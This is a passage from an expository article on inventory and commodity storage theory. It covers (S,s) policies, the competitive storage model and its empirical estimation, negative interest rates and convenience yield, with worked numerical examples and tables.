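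*Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (Feinberg, 2016) reports that Edward Zabel found and repaired gaps in the original proof. Zabel's *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory* also showed that the cost functions need not be smooth.

### No final period, and where the result fails

Many firms have no last period to work back from, a case Donald Iglehart addressed in 1963 in *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*. He found that the two levels stay within bounds as the number of periods grows, and showed that their limiting values give the best policy for an infinite horizon. If costs and the distribution of demand stay the same, a manager can then use one pair of numbers indefinitely. Iglehart obtained similar results for deliveries that take time to arrive, where the manager must count goods on order as part of the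 stock. Later authors had to repair gaps in his proof as well. Perera and Sethi (2023), in *A survey of stochastic inventory models with fixed costs*, describe the (s, S) rule as the most widely used in research on random demand with fixed ordering costs.

The result can fail if shortages cost too little. If a unit costs 100 and the discount factor is 0.95, delaying the purchase of a unit owed to a customer by one period saves 5 in present value. If the shortage costs only 3 per period, the seller does best never to buy the unit. With an infinite horizon and a constant shortage cost of q per unit per period, Feinberg's condition reduces to q > (1 − α)p, where α is the discount factor, p is the unit price, and the right-hand side is the saving from one period's delay. A finite horizon requires a higher shortage cost. If q is 20 and one period is left, filling an order costs 100 and saves only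 20, so the seller should leave any backlog unfilled, however large. The result holds at every horizon if q exceeds p, or if the seller faces a suitable charge for whatever it still owes at the end.

(S,s) policies may no longer be optimal when the supplier limits the size of deliveries, as Feinberg notes. Scarf's argument depends on the shop being able to reach S from any lower stock by paying the fee, which makes the cost the same at every stock level below s. With a delivery limit, the cost varies. If the supplier in the one-period example can deliver at most 10 units per order, a shop with 60 units can reach 70 but not 90. It should order only when its stock is below 65, since above that point 10 more units save less than the fee of 20. Bulk discounts also change the rule, as Arrow and colleagues pointed out, because the price per unit then depends on how far below S the stock has fallen.

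Shortage costs can also violate the convexity assumed in the proof that (S,s) policies are optimal. A bank branch that runs out of foreign currency may have to pay for an emergency delivery, and part of that cost is the same however many customers are waiting. The expected value of this fixed part grows as stock falls but stops growing once the branch is certain to run out, so expected cost is not convex around a stock of zero. *The Optimality of (s, S) Policies for a Stochastic Inventory Problem* concluded that an (S,s) rule is still optimal if larger demands are never more likely than smaller ones. *Optimality conditions for an (s, S) policy* (2002) disputed the K-convexity argument behind that conclusion. The rule may still do well in such cases, but the proof no longer guarantees that it is optimal.

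### Speculating on the price

In Scarf's model the price of the goods is constant, so nobody has reason to hold stock in the hope of a price rise. Hall and Rust (2007), in *The (S,s) policy is an optimal trading strategy*, added this motive. Their trader buys a commodity at a wholesale price that changes daily and sells it to customers at a retail price. They proved that the best strategy is still an (S,s) rule if the trader does not expect to lose by selling. The strong form of this condition requires today's retail price to be at least the discounted wholesale price expected tomorrow, so that a sale brings in enough to replace the unit sold. The levels S and s now vary with today's wholesale price and whatever else helps to predict tomorrow's.

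As a simplified example, suppose the retail price is 120, the storage fee is 1, and tomorrow's expected wholesale price, after discounting, is 100 whatever today's price is. A unit brings in 120 if it sells today and is otherwise worth 99, because it saves the trader 100 tomorrow but costs 1 to store. If demand is again uniform between 0 and 100, a trader who pays p per unit should stock up until the chance of not selling the last unit is (120 − p)/21. A fixed cost of 20 puts s about 14 units below S.

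| Wholesale price today | S | s |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 24 | 10 |
| 110 | 48 | 34 |
| 105 | 71 | 58 |
| 100 | 95 | 81 |

A trader with 60 units should buy nothing at a price of 105 but buy 35 more at 100, even if nothing has sold in between. Under a fixed (S,s) rule, by contrast, only sales can trigger an order. This large response to price depends on the low price being temporary. If tomorrow's expected price fell along with today's, buying later would cost no more than buying now, and the trader would have much less reason to stock up.

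When today's price is below 99, the trader expects to profit from a unit even if no customer wants it. The net holding cost is then negative, so a constant storage fee no longer limits the stock. The limit has to come from something else, such as warehouse capacity or storage charges that rise as the warehouse fills.

The example also shows why Hall and Rust needed their condition. If tomorrow's expected wholesale price were 125 after discounting, an unsold unit would be worth 124, more than the 120 a customer pays, so the trader would rather turn customers away. A larger stock makes the last unit more likely to stay unsold, so each additional unit would be worth more than the one before, which is the opposite of what the proof requires. Scarf (2000), in *Optimal Inventory Policies When Sales Are Discretionary*, found that under the classical conditions an (S,s) rule is also optimal for sellers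 who may choose to meet only part of the demand.

Hall and Rust developed their model with a US steel wholesaler in mind, and examined its detailed records in *An Empirical Model of Inventory Investment by Durable Commodity Intermediaries* (1999). The firm bought and sold infrequently, its orders varied considerably in size, and its stocks did not keep a stable ratio to sales. If S and s were fixed and customers bought only a little at a time, every order would be slightly larger than S − s. Values of S and s that change with the price can explain the variation in order size, and Hall and Rust found that an optimal trading strategy approximated the firm's behaviour well for individual products. Large, irregular sales could also explain some of the variation, since they can take the stock far below s before the firm reorders.

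The wholesaler's records also have a gap that the theory would predict. *Econometric Methods for Endogenously Sampled Time Series* (Hall and Rust, 2002) explains that researchers see the wholesale price only at certain times, which depend partly on the price itself. A firm that follows a price-dependent (S,s) rule buys more readily when steel is cheap, so the average of the prices it paid will tend to be lower than the average market price.

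## Commodity storage in a competitive market

Hall and Rust's steel trader is too small to affect the wholesale price, but a whole market of traders does affect it. When traders all buy grain to store, they push up today's price, and when they sell it next year, they push down next year's. A model of the whole market therefore has to determine the price and the stock together. Gustafson (1958), in *Carryover levels for grains*, did this for the US Department of Agriculture, with random harvests. Scheinkman and Schechtman (1983), in *A Simple Competitive Model with Production and Storage*, added producers who choose how much effort to put into next year's output. Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, applied the theory, which economists call the competitive storage model, to thirteen commodities.

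### The equilibrium condition

Farmers bring in one harvest a year, and its size depends on the weather. The supply z is this year's harvest plus whatever survives of last year's stock. Traders buy x units of it to store, and consumers get the remaining z − x. Consumers who buy c units pay a price of F(c) for each, which falls as c rises. (In the previous section F was a probability; here it is a demand curve.)

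The traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected profit, and each takes the price as given. They get no benefit from the stock while they hold it, so they can profit only if the price rises. The total stock x cannot be negative, because nobody can eat grain from a future harvest.

In equilibrium, the price at a supply of z is

p(z) = max{ ((1 − d)/(1 + r)) E p(z′) − k, F(z) },

where z′ is next year's supply, which equals (1 − d)x plus the next harvest, and E is the average over possible harvests. The stock x is the amount that makes F(z − x) equal to p(z).

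The first term in the braces is the value of a unit to a trader who stores it. Only a share 1 − d survives until next year, the revenue comes a year later so it is divided by 1 + r, and the trader pays the storage fee k at the start. The second term, F(z), is the price if consumers buy the whole supply. If a stored unit is worth more than F(z), traders buy grain and bid up the price until storing another unit brings no expected profit. If it is worth less, they store nothing and the price is F(z).

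While traders hold a stock, the condition requires the expected price next year to be (1 + r)(p + k)/(1 − d). When r and d are small, the price is expected to rise by about (r + d)p + k, just enough to cover the cost of holding a unit. This is the holding cost from the first section without the risk of loss.

### A two-year example

Suppose F(c) = 300 − 2c, supply today is 120, the next harvest averages 100, and consumers buy everything available next year. Without storage, the price would be 60 today and average 100 next year. Each unit that traders store raises today's price by 2 and, if none of it decays, lowers next year's expected price by 2. Without holding costs, they would store 10 units, and both prices would be 80.

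With interest of 5% and a storage fee of 5, the condition becomes

60 + 2x = (100 − 2x)/1.05 − 5,

so traders store about 7.7 units. The table compares this with other holding costs.

| Holding costs | Units stored | Price today | Expected price next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| r = 5%, k = 5 | 7.7 | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| r = 5%, k = 15 | 5.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| r = 5%, d = 10%, k = 0 | 7.3 | 74.5 | 86.9 |

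Because this demand curve is a straight line, only the average of the next harvest matters, as long as no harvest is large enough to push the price to zero.

Traders also store nothing when today's price is above a cut-off. If they store nothing, next year's expected price is 100, so with r = 5% and k = 5 a stored unit is worth 100/1.05 − 5, or about 90.2, which is the cut-off. Today's price is at least that high whenever supply is below about 105, so consumers buy the whole supply. Above 105, traders store about half of each additional unit.

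### When traders can store again

In a market without a final year, grain that consumers do not need next year can be stored again. *Speculation on Primary Commodities* (McLaren, 1992) gives an exact solution for a market in which each harvest is either normal or a drought and every drought uses up the stock. To apply it to the same demand curve, suppose the harvest is 110 with 80% probability and 60 otherwise, so it still averages 100. Interest is 5%, the fee is 5 and nothing decays.

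Traders now store about 71% of the supply in excess of 98.9 units. With a supply of 120, they store 14.9 units, nearly twice as many as in the two-year example. One reason is that next year's traders will also want grain to store, which supports the price this year's traders will receive. The other is the chance of a drought. If every harvest were exactly 100, traders would store only 8.7 units.

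Most cases have no such formula, because the unknown in the equilibrium condition is a whole function, the price at every possible supply. QuantEcon's online lecture *Commodity Prices* shows how to compute it. One starts with a guess, such as F, uses it as next year's price on the right-hand side, and solves for today's price at each supply. One then repeats the procedure with the resulting function until the function stops changing. Each round allows traders one more year in which to store. In the example with droughts, at a supply of 120, they store 7.7 units in the first round, as in the two-year example. The next rounds give 11.0, 12.7 and 13.7 units, approaching 14.9.

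### Spikes and calm periods

The next table follows this market from a year in which traders have no stock left, through four normal harvests and then two droughts.

| Harvest | Supply | Stored | Price | Price without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110.0 | 7.9 | 95.7 | 80 |
| 110 | 117.9 | 13.4 | 91.1 | 80 |
| 110 | 123.4 | 17.4 | 87.9 | 80 |
| 110 | 127.4 | 20.1 | 85.6 | 80 |
| 60 | 80.1 | 0 | 139.7 | 180 |
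| 60 | 60.0 | 0 | 180.0 | 180 |

Traders hold stocks when the price is below a cut-off of about 102, and today's price then depends on the price they expect next year. They spread a surplus over several years, so a low price this year usually means a low price next year too. Above the cut-off, there is no stock to soften a poor harvest, and the price depends only on supply. Storage softens the effect of the first drought in the table, but the second has its full effect.

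This is also why prices are skewed. The price falls by only about 6 if supply is 10 units above 98.9, because traders store most of the extra grain, but it rises by 20 if supply is 10 units below. So even harvests that vary symmetrically would produce prices with a longer tail on the high side. In this example, the rarity of droughts adds to the skewness. The price averages 100 in the long run but is below 96 in four years out of five.

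Deaton and Laroque set out to explain the skew in commodity prices, their rare but violent spikes, and the strong link between one year's price and the next in normal times. Wheat had such a spike in 1972–73, when world production fell by less than 2% while stocks were almost negligible, and the annual price more than doubled. In practice, grain stocks have run out when they reach the minimum the trade needs to keep operating, which is about 20% of a year's use.

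In the example, storing grain loses money in most years. After a long run of normal harvests, the price is close to 80. A trader who buys a unit at that price and pays the storage fee must sell it for about 89 next year to break even. If the next harvest is normal, the unit sells for 80 and the trader loses about 9. If there is a drought, it sells for about 126 and the trader gains about 37. A loss is four times as likely as a gain, so the expected profit is zero.

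In *The Economic Role of Commodity Storage*, Wright and Williams model producers who respond to expected prices and find that storage makes production more variable. A large carryover lowers the price farmers expect for the next crop, so they have reason to plant less after a good harvest and more when stocks have run out.

### Existence, uniqueness and the largest stock

Scheinkman and Schechtman proved that an equilibrium exists in their version of the model. Gouel and colleagues give general conditions under which there is exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which the same rule connects the price to supply every year. In the basic version of these conditions, the demand curve must be continuous, always slope downwards and have a highest possible price. The expected value of a unit from the next harvest, after decay and discounting, must exceed the storage fee. Interest and decay together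 must be positive, or meet a long-run version of that condition if interest rates vary. The theorem does not rule out bubbles or other equilibria in which the rule changes over time.

Gouel and colleagues also assume free disposal, meaning that anybody can throw grain away at no cost, so the price never falls below zero. This puts a maximum on the stock. In the two-year example with r = 5% and k = 5, if the next harvest is certain to be 100 and today's supply is so large that grain is free, traders will store 47.4 units and no more. Next year's price is then 5.25, which has a present value of 5 and just covers the storage fee. Consumers take 150 units when grain is free, so any supply beyond about 197 is thrown away.

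This maximum depends on the storage fee k. If k is zero, a free unit is worth keeping as long as it might be valuable later. The price may then never reach zero, and free disposal does not limit the stockpile.

Consumption can still keep the stock finite. Schechtman (1977), in *A Grain Storage Problem, with Random Production*, proved that if harvests have an upper limit, there is a level of supply above which next year's supply will be lower whatever the harvest. This requires positive interest, decay, or a storage fee. In the example with droughts, the stock approaches 26.9 units over a long run of normal harvests but never exceeds it, because at that level consumers use 110 units a year, as much as the best harvest. Schechtman also proved that if the worst harvest has a positive probability, the stock is certain to run out again and again.

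### How each cost changes the stock

Schechtman showed that at any given supply, a higher cost of storing another unit or heavier discounting of future income reduces storage. The proof is for a single seller and uses marginal revenue in place of F, but it carries over to a competitive market because it relies on marginal revenue falling as sales rise, and F also falls as sales rise. Gouel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about interest rates that change over time. If one economy's rates are never higher than another's, its commodity price at a given supply is never lower. Consumers buy less at a higher price, which leaves more in storage.

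In the example with droughts, the effect of the fee is large.

| Storage fee k | Limit of the stock after many normal harvests | Price in a drought that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 110 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 126 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 153 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 179 |

Nobody ever stores anything once the fee exceeds about 15.2. Without storage, a normal harvest sells for 80 and next year's price averages 100, which has a present value of 95.2, so a higher fee would exceed the expected gain from storing. Under the square-root rule, by contrast, a higher holding cost reduces a cash balance but never eliminates it.

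Decay can either reduce or increase storage. It reduced storage in the two-year example with a supply of 120. With a supply of 170, interest of 5% and no fee, traders store 34.6 units if nothing decays and 35.5 if a tenth does. Only 31.9 of the 35.5 units survive. Decay discourages storage because each stored unit delivers less grain, but it also encourages storage because the surviving grain is scarcer and sells for more. The second effect is stronger when the stock is large. Schechtman therefore needed extra conditions to prove that faster decay reduces storage. In a competitive market, the main condition is that consumers spend more in total when they buy more, which fails in the example once they buy more than 75 units.

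The storage fee and interest also have different effects when demand changes. Suppose consumers become willing to pay only half as much for any given quantity. If interest is the only holding cost, the interest cost per unit halves along with prices, and traders in the two-year example still store 9.0 units. With a fixed fee of 5, they cut their stock from 7.7 units to 6.5. Schechtman proved in general that a proportional fall in demand reduces storage only if there is a storage fee.

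### Why the limit comes from the market

In the earlier models, a shop or household stops adding to its stock because another unit would be less useful to it. A trader in a competitive market has no such reason to stop, because the last unit of a large holding sells for the same price as the first, and in equilibrium the trader expects to break even on both. The model therefore determines the total stock but not how much each trader holds.

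The total amount stored is limited because storage narrows the price gap that makes it profitable. In the two-year example without holding costs, the two years' prices differ by 40 when nobody stores. Each stored unit narrows the gap by 4, so it disappears after 10 units. With holding costs, traders stop earlier, when the remaining gap just covers the cost.

No trader has to intend this. Suppose traders have stored 5 units, so the gap is still 20. Storing one more unit earns a trader about 20 but narrows the gap by 4, which costs the owners of the 5 units already stored about 20 in total. A competitive trader ignores that loss because it falls on others. A trader who owned the whole stock would count it and stop at 5 units, buying at 70, selling at 90 on average and making a profit of 100.

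Markets with a few traders fall between monopoly and competition. McLaren studied them because a handful of very large firms dominated the world grain trade. With n traders, where n is at least two, the stock after any run of good harvests is n/(n + 1) of the competitive stock. Two traders would hold two thirds as much as a competitive market, and nine would hold 90%. Prices would vary more than under competition.

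If traders have different costs, the cheapest storage sets the limit. Suppose most traders in the two-year example pay a fee of 5, while one has unlimited space at a fee of 4. At the stock of 7.7 units, that trader still makes a profit on each unit and will buy more. If the trader expands until the profit is gone, the total reaches 8.0, where everyone else would lose money by storing. Cheaper storage has then moved almost the whole stock to one owner but increased it by only 3%. (Such a trader would have some power over the price and might prefer to stop a little earlier.)

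### Continuous trading and full warehouses

Oil and metals have no annual harvest, and their prices change daily, so some recent versions of the model allow continuous trading. Karimi and colleagues (2026) contrast their model with studies that value a storage facility while taking the commodity's price as given. In their model, the decision to store feeds back into demand, and the two together determine the price.

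Trofimov (2022), in *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price in Continuous Time*, also limited the market's storage space. Storage is otherwise free and nothing decays, so interest is the only holding cost. While warehouses are neither empty nor full, the expected price rises at the rate of interest. When they are empty, it rises more slowly, so nobody wants to buy grain or oil to store.

Surpluses in this model shrink gradually, and traders account for the surplus still to come. If the market has 10 units in stock and a current surplus of 2 units a month that shrinks at a rate of 20% a month, traders expect another 2/0.2 = 10 units. While they are trading, the price is the same as if the market had 20 units in stock and no surplus.

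When the warehouses are full, the price can be expected to rise faster than the rate of interest, and traders who want to store more have no room. The gap between today's price and the expected price then persists, and any further surplus has its full effect on today's price because none of it can be stored. Trofimov gives the example of April 2020, when commercial oil storage in the United States was nearly full and the price of West Texas Intermediate, the main US grade of crude oil, collapsed. The model doesn't allow prices below zero, but on 20 April the futures contract closest to delivery settled at about minus $37 a barrel.

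## What commodity prices reveal about storage costs and stockouts

Economists have annual prices for many commodities going back to 1900 but much less data on stocks, so they usually test the competitive storage model using prices alone. They estimate the holding cost and demand curve that best fit the prices, then infer from these how much traders stored.

### Two kinds of year

In 1992 Deaton and Laroque tested whether prices follow the pattern the model predicts. Below the cut-off price, where traders hold stock, next year's expected price rises and falls with today's. Above the cut-off, next year's expected price is the same however high today's price is. In the earlier drought example, it is about 113 after any stockout.

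Next year's price is also harder to predict after a stockout. In the same example, it will be either 96 or 180 after a stockout, and either 80 or 126 after a long run of normal harvests. Deaton and Laroque found that, for most of the thirteen commodities, the average and the variability of next year's price depended on today's price as the theory predicts.

### Whether storage can explain persistent prices

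The model could produce the right pattern with the wrong magnitudes. Deaton and Laroque checked the magnitudes in 1995 and 1996 by estimating the model and comparing its prices with real ones. They concentrated on persistence, which economists measure by the correlation between one year's price and the next. The correlation is zero if this year's price doesn't help predict next year's, and close to one if prices change slowly. Gouel and Legrand (2015), in *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Trending Commodity Prices*, calculated this correlation for the same thirteen commodities, using inflation-adjusted prices from 1900 to 2011, and found that it was 0.70 for sugar and at least 0.82 for each of the others.

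Storage makes prices somewhat persistent even if each harvest is unrelated to the last. In the example with droughts, the correlation would be zero without storage. It is about 0.35 with a storage fee of 2, 0.25 with a fee of 5 and 0.10 with a fee of 10, all far below the real figures. Deaton and Laroque (1996), in *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics*, concluded that speculators' storage could not explain the persistence of actual prices. If so, most of that persistence must come from something else, such as slow changes in demand, which makes it a poor guide to storage costs.

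Gouel and Legrand later showed how hard it is to get such figures from the model. They simulated many centuries of prices with harvests that typically varied by 5%. Demand was so unresponsive that a 10% rise in price cut consumption by only 0.5%, so without storage a 5% shortfall would double the price. Even with free storage, fewer than one simulated century in twenty had a correlation as high as 0.8. Making demand less responsive raised the correlation, because shortages then raise prices more and storage becomes more profitable. A researcher who fits the model to very persistent prices will therefore tend to find low storage fees and unresponsive demand, whether or not storage caused the persistence.

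### A finer grid and a fixed fee

Part of Deaton and Laroque's negative result came from a numerical error. A computer calculates the model's price at a limited number of supply levels and joins these points with a smooth curve. But the true curve has a corner at the cut-off, where traders start to store, and if the points are too far apart, the smooth curve puts that corner in the wrong place.

Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2011), in *The Empirical Relevance of the Competitive Storage Model*, repeated the estimation with Deaton and Laroque's data and method, but with a grid of 1,000 points. The change of grid alone altered the estimates considerably for most commodities. They also estimated a version that replaced Deaton and Laroque's proportional decay with a fixed storage fee per unit and no decay. For coffee, copper, jute, maize, palm oil, sugar and tin, the results supported a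 positive fee and no decay, and the model's prices were as persistent as the real ones. Stockouts were infrequent for all of these except sugar.

*Storage arbitrage and commodity price volatility* (Cafiero, Bobenrieth and Bobenrieth, 2011), a chapter for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, extended this work to more recent prices and confirmed the earlier paper's main result. It kept the more accurate grid, allowed people to throw away surplus stock, and removed a steady long-run trend from prices before estimating the model.

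Nicolas Legrand also reproduced the 2011 estimates, in *“The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model” by Cafiero et al*, but found them sensitive to the statistical method and to the use of annual averages. Averaging alone can create persistence. If each year's crop comes in at the end of September, its price applies to the last three months of that calendar year and the first nine of the next. Each calendar-year average then mixes the prices of two crops, and neighbouring years share one of them. Even if the prices of successive crops were uncorrelated, the averages for neighbouring years would have a correlation of 0.3.

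### Falling prices mistaken for large stocks

The model was meant to explain price spikes by stockouts, but the better fit implied that stockouts hardly ever happened. When Gouel and Legrand fitted the model to prices from 1900 to 2011 without allowing for a trend, it implied that palm oil ran out once in 112 years, sugar ran out three times, and the other eleven commodities never ran out. On average, the estimated cut-off was 4.5 times the commodity's average price. For wheat, the model put the normal price 80% above the observed average, which would mean that supplies were unusually plentiful for almost the whole period.

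Gouel and Legrand attributed the low estimates of the storage fee to long-run price trends. Their linear trend for wheat, adjusted for inflation, falls by about three quarters over the period. Prices are therefore mostly high early in the series and mostly low later, so neighbouring years resemble each other regardless of what traders do. A model without a trend can produce this resemblance only through storage, so its estimated fee has to be low enough to make large stocks worthwhile.

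They therefore estimated the trend together with the fee and the demand curve, using either a steady rate of change or a curve that could bend. For every commodity, at least one version with a trend did better than the version without, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The table compares models with and without a trend for seven of the commodities, showing the annual fee as a percentage of the model's average price.

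| Commodity | Fee without trend | Fee with best trend | Stockouts without trend | Stockouts with best trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 0.13% | 3.25% | 0 | 12 |
| Sugar | 0.94% | 2.43% | 3 | 8 |
| Coffee | 0.59% | 1.41% | 0 | 1 |
| Wheat | 0 | 1.11% | 0 | 1 |
| Copper | 0.72% | 1.09% | 0 | 0 |
| Rice | 0 | 0.30% | 0 | 1 |
| Tin | 0.63% | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Standard Commodity Storage Model*, provide some independent support for the sugar estimate. They used sugar prices only from 1921 onwards, because the market may have changed around then. They did not remove a trend from the prices, yet their estimated storage fee was 2.23% of the average price, close to the 2.43% in the table.

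The number of stockouts is much less certain, because it depends on how flexible the price trend is. For maize, Gouel and Legrand found no stockouts with a steady trend, 3 with a curve and 12 with a more flexible curve. For sugar, the figures were 5, 8 and 16. A flexible trend can follow slow movements in the price, which leaves less persistence for storage to explain and so makes stockouts more likely. For wheat, the model with the best trend gives a 97% chance of at least two stockouts in a period of this length, but the prices imply only one. The model failed to reproduce the main features of banana, jute and tea prices with any of the trends.

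The traders in this model also ignore the trend, although it affects their profits. If the price of wheat is falling by 1.3% a year, a trader who holds wheat loses that much on top of interest and the fee. That loss is slightly larger than the estimated fee. Bobenrieth, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the empirical commodity storage model back on track*, argue that overlooking even a trend that seems negligible had derailed earlier estimates. The traders in their model take the trend into account.

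### Fees, interest and spoilage

With Gouel and Legrand's best trends, the estimated storage fees range from zero to 3.25% of the average price, with maize at the top. At their assumed interest rate of 5% a year, a trader who buys maize at the average price needs the price to rise by about 8.4% over a year to break even. A wheat trader needs a rise of about 6.2%. Interest is the larger part of the cost for all thirteen commodities.

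These fees look too low, at least for grain. Gouel and Legrand cite a World Bank and FAO figure of $24.24 for storing a ton of wheat in the United States in 2009, about a tenth of its price, while their own estimate is close to 1% of the price. In the US corn data described earlier, storage and interest together averaged 20% of the harvest price. The estimates may be low because mills and merchants benefit from having grain at hand. The model leaves out this benefit, so an estimated fee may be the actual fee minus the benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. Only those for maize, jute and sugar are more than two standard errors above zero.

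The evidence that decay matters little comes mainly from the seven commodities for which Cafiero and colleagues found support for a model without it. Gouel and Legrand assumed no decay, so their results don't test this separately. It is also hard to distinguish decay from interest using prices. If interest were 2% and 3% of the stock spoiled each year, traders would need the price to rise by about 5.2% before fees, almost the same as with 5% interest and no decay. All thirteen commodities also keep well enough to be traded from one year to the next. Interest and fees probably limit stocks of such goods more than spoilage does, but this is probably not true of perishable goods such as fresh fish.

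Stockouts are harder to establish from prices alone. These studies count a stockout in any year when the price rose above the estimated cut-off, without checking whether warehouses were empty. Stocks available for sale probably do sometimes reach zero, since the studies repeatedly find that sugar ran out and many other prices have spiked. But a count such as 12 stockouts for maize is an estimate that depends on the model and its trend, rather than a historical record.

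### Adding quantities

Prices alone also don't reveal how large a stock is. In the example with droughts, the harvest is either 110 or 60, consumers pay 300 − 2c per unit when they consume c units, and the stock approaches 26.9 units after many normal harvests. In a second market, the harvest is either 120 or 20, and consumers pay 200 − c per unit. Harvests there vary twice as much around the same average, but each missing unit raises the price by only half as much. Prices in the two markets are identical every year, yet the stock in the second approaches 53.8 units. Deaton and Laroque proved in 1996 that this problem is general, so anyone who estimates the model from prices has to assume a size for the harvest variations.

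Gouel and Legrand (2025), in *The Role of Storage in Commodity Markets*, therefore used quantities as well as prices in what they describe as the first full empirical test of the model. They combined the world's main staple foods into one index, which in a 2021 version of the study consists of the calories in maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. The earlier estimates had only random harvests, but in this model farmers respond to expected prices and there are four kinds of shock. The shocks include changes in demand that can last several years and advance news about production.

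Gouel and Legrand compare the storage model with the data indirectly. They fit a simple linear model of supply and demand both to the real data and to data generated by the storage model, then adjust the storage model until the two sets of results are as close as possible. The linear model doesn't have to describe the market correctly, because they use it only to compare the two sets of data.

The storage model reproduced most features of the data that Legrand and Gouel examined, including the high persistence of prices. But in a 2022 working-paper version of their study, they attributed at most 42% of that persistence to storage, and the rest to the long-run trend, persistent changes in demand and news about production. By that estimate, Deaton and Laroque were partly right in 1996, since storage accounts for less than half of the persistence they were trying to explain.

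The published study found that supply shocks are the main cause of changes in food markets. Price spikes are a partial exception because, according to the 2022 working paper, every spike of the previous 60 years coincided with a large increase in demand. A model fitted only to prices, with random harvests as its only source of shocks, would treat such an increase as a bad harvest, because both leave the market equally short of grain.

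## When holding costs fail to limit a stock

In the studies of commodity prices, traders pay interest of about 5% a year, so holding a stock costs them money even if storage is free. If interest and decay were also zero, holding a stock would cost nothing. The classical proofs that the competitive storage model has an equilibrium exclude this case by requiring the interest rate plus the decay rate, r + d, to be positive.

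### Long spells of negative interest

When interest rates are negative, borrowers gain by holding goods. A trader who borrows 100 at −2% to buy a unit of grain repays only 98 a year later, and so gains 2 if the grain sells for the same price. One year of negative interest increases storage only slightly. In the two-year example without other holding costs, traders store 10.4 units at −2%, compared with 10 at zero interest.

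A long spell of negative rates has a much larger effect because the gain compounds. At −2%, a sale for 100 is worth 122 today if it is ten years away, 275 if it is 50 years away, and 304 if it is 55 years away. No consumer in the example pays more than 300, so traders could outbid all of them and put the whole harvest into storage. Their later sales would push down the future price, but if the negative rate lasts forever, a long enough wait makes up for any fall that leaves the price above zero, so no finite stock is an equilibrium. Gouel and colleagues describe the price reaching its upper bound while investors still have a reason to hold inventories.

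Real interest rates vary, so Gouel and colleagues replaced r with the long-run yield on safe bonds. If q(n) is today's price of a bond that pays 1 after n years, this yield is the value that −(ln q(n))/n approaches as n grows. The condition requires the yield plus the decay rate to be positive, so rates can be negative for years without violating it.

The average interest rate alone doesn't determine whether the condition holds. Suppose nothing decays and the rate is −2% half the time and 4% the other half, so it averages 1%. If the rate has a 10% chance of switching each year, the long-run yield is about 0.6% and the condition holds. If the chance is only 1%, so that spells last a century on average, the yield is about −1.2% and the condition fails. The threshold is a 4% chance, or spells of 25 years on average. Long negative spells matter because a bond's price averages over all possible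 futures, and the futures with the longest negative spells contribute the most. If the grain decayed by 2% a year, the condition would hold even with century-long spells.

The condition leaves out the storage fee, which can keep holding costly even when interest is slightly negative. If interest is −2% and the fee is 5, a trader who buys a unit at 100 borrows 105 and repays 102.9, so the price has to rise by 2.9% for the trader to break even. But the fee is fixed, while the gain from negative interest grows with the price and exceeds the fee once the price is above 245.

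Interest limits storage at ordinary positive rates. In the two-year example with a fee of 5, if the rate rises from 5% to 10%, traders cut their stock from 7.7 units to 6.8. Today's price falls from 75.5 to 73.6, and next year's expected price rises from 84.5 to 86.4. In the market with droughts, the same increase lowers the level that the stock approaches after many normal harvests from 26.9 units to about 16, so a drought then raises the price to about 148 instead of 126.

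### Stocks that pay for themselves

A unit's yield can also outweigh its holding cost. If g is the yield as a share of the unit's price p, the net holding cost per unit of value is

r + d + h + k/p − g,

where h is again the risk of loss and k the storage fee.

Suppose a machine costs 1,000, and each year interest costs 4% of that price, wear 10%, the risk of loss 1%, and space 2%. Holding the machine then costs 17% a year. If it earns 25% a year, its net holding cost is −8%, and the owner is 80 a year better off for having it. The same is true of every additional machine that earns as much.

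Growth then stops only if the yield falls or the owner runs out of money or space. If each additional machine earns 0.1 percentage points less than the one before, the yield falls to 17% after 80 machines, and the owner should stop buying. Heavy buying can also lower the yield by pushing up the price of machines. Limited finance may only delay growth, because income from the machines helps to buy more. An owner who borrows nothing and reinvests everything keeps 12% a year after wear, losses and rent, which doubles the number of machines in about six years if the yield doesn't fall.

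Growth in supply can cause a similar problem for a whole market. In the continuous-time storage model of Karimi and colleagues, the amount available to the market tends to grow at a rate m before decay and sales reduce it. Their proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that m is at most r + d, but a market might have an equilibrium even when m is higher.

### Convenience yield

Owners of raw materials may benefit from keeping them in storage, even while the materials sit unused. Cristiano and Paesani, in *Kaldor and the relationship between ‘normal backwardation’ and the theory of storage*, trace this idea to a 1939 essay by the economist Nicholas Kaldor. A producer with materials at hand avoids the trouble of ordering frequent deliveries or waiting for them. Kaldor called this benefit a convenience yield and subtracted it from the carrying cost, so the net cost could be negative. In his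 account, the expected price rise must equal the interest, storage and wastage costs plus a risk premium, minus the convenience yield.

Kaldor also thought that the yield on the last unit falls sharply once a stock exceeds normal requirements. Suppose a flour mill's wheat costs 10% of its value a year to hold, and the convenience yield on the last ton is 30% a year divided by the number of weeks' supply in stock. If the mill expects a steady price, it should hold three weeks' supply, where the yield is 10%. If it expects the price to fall by 5% a year, it should still hold two weeks' supply. A convenience yield can therefore lead a firm to hold stock whose price it expects to fall, but the stock remains finite because the yield falls as the stock grows.

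The evidence for convenience yield comes largely from futures contracts, which fix a price now for delivery later. Holbrook Working compared US wheat stocks between 1895 and 1930 with the gap between the Chicago futures prices for July and September. When stocks were small, September wheat was often cheaper than July wheat, yet people still held some. If storage should stop where its cost equals the expected price rise, people should not carry stocks when the later price is lower. Brennan (1976), in *The Supply of Storage*, asked why they do, and convenience yield is the standard answer.

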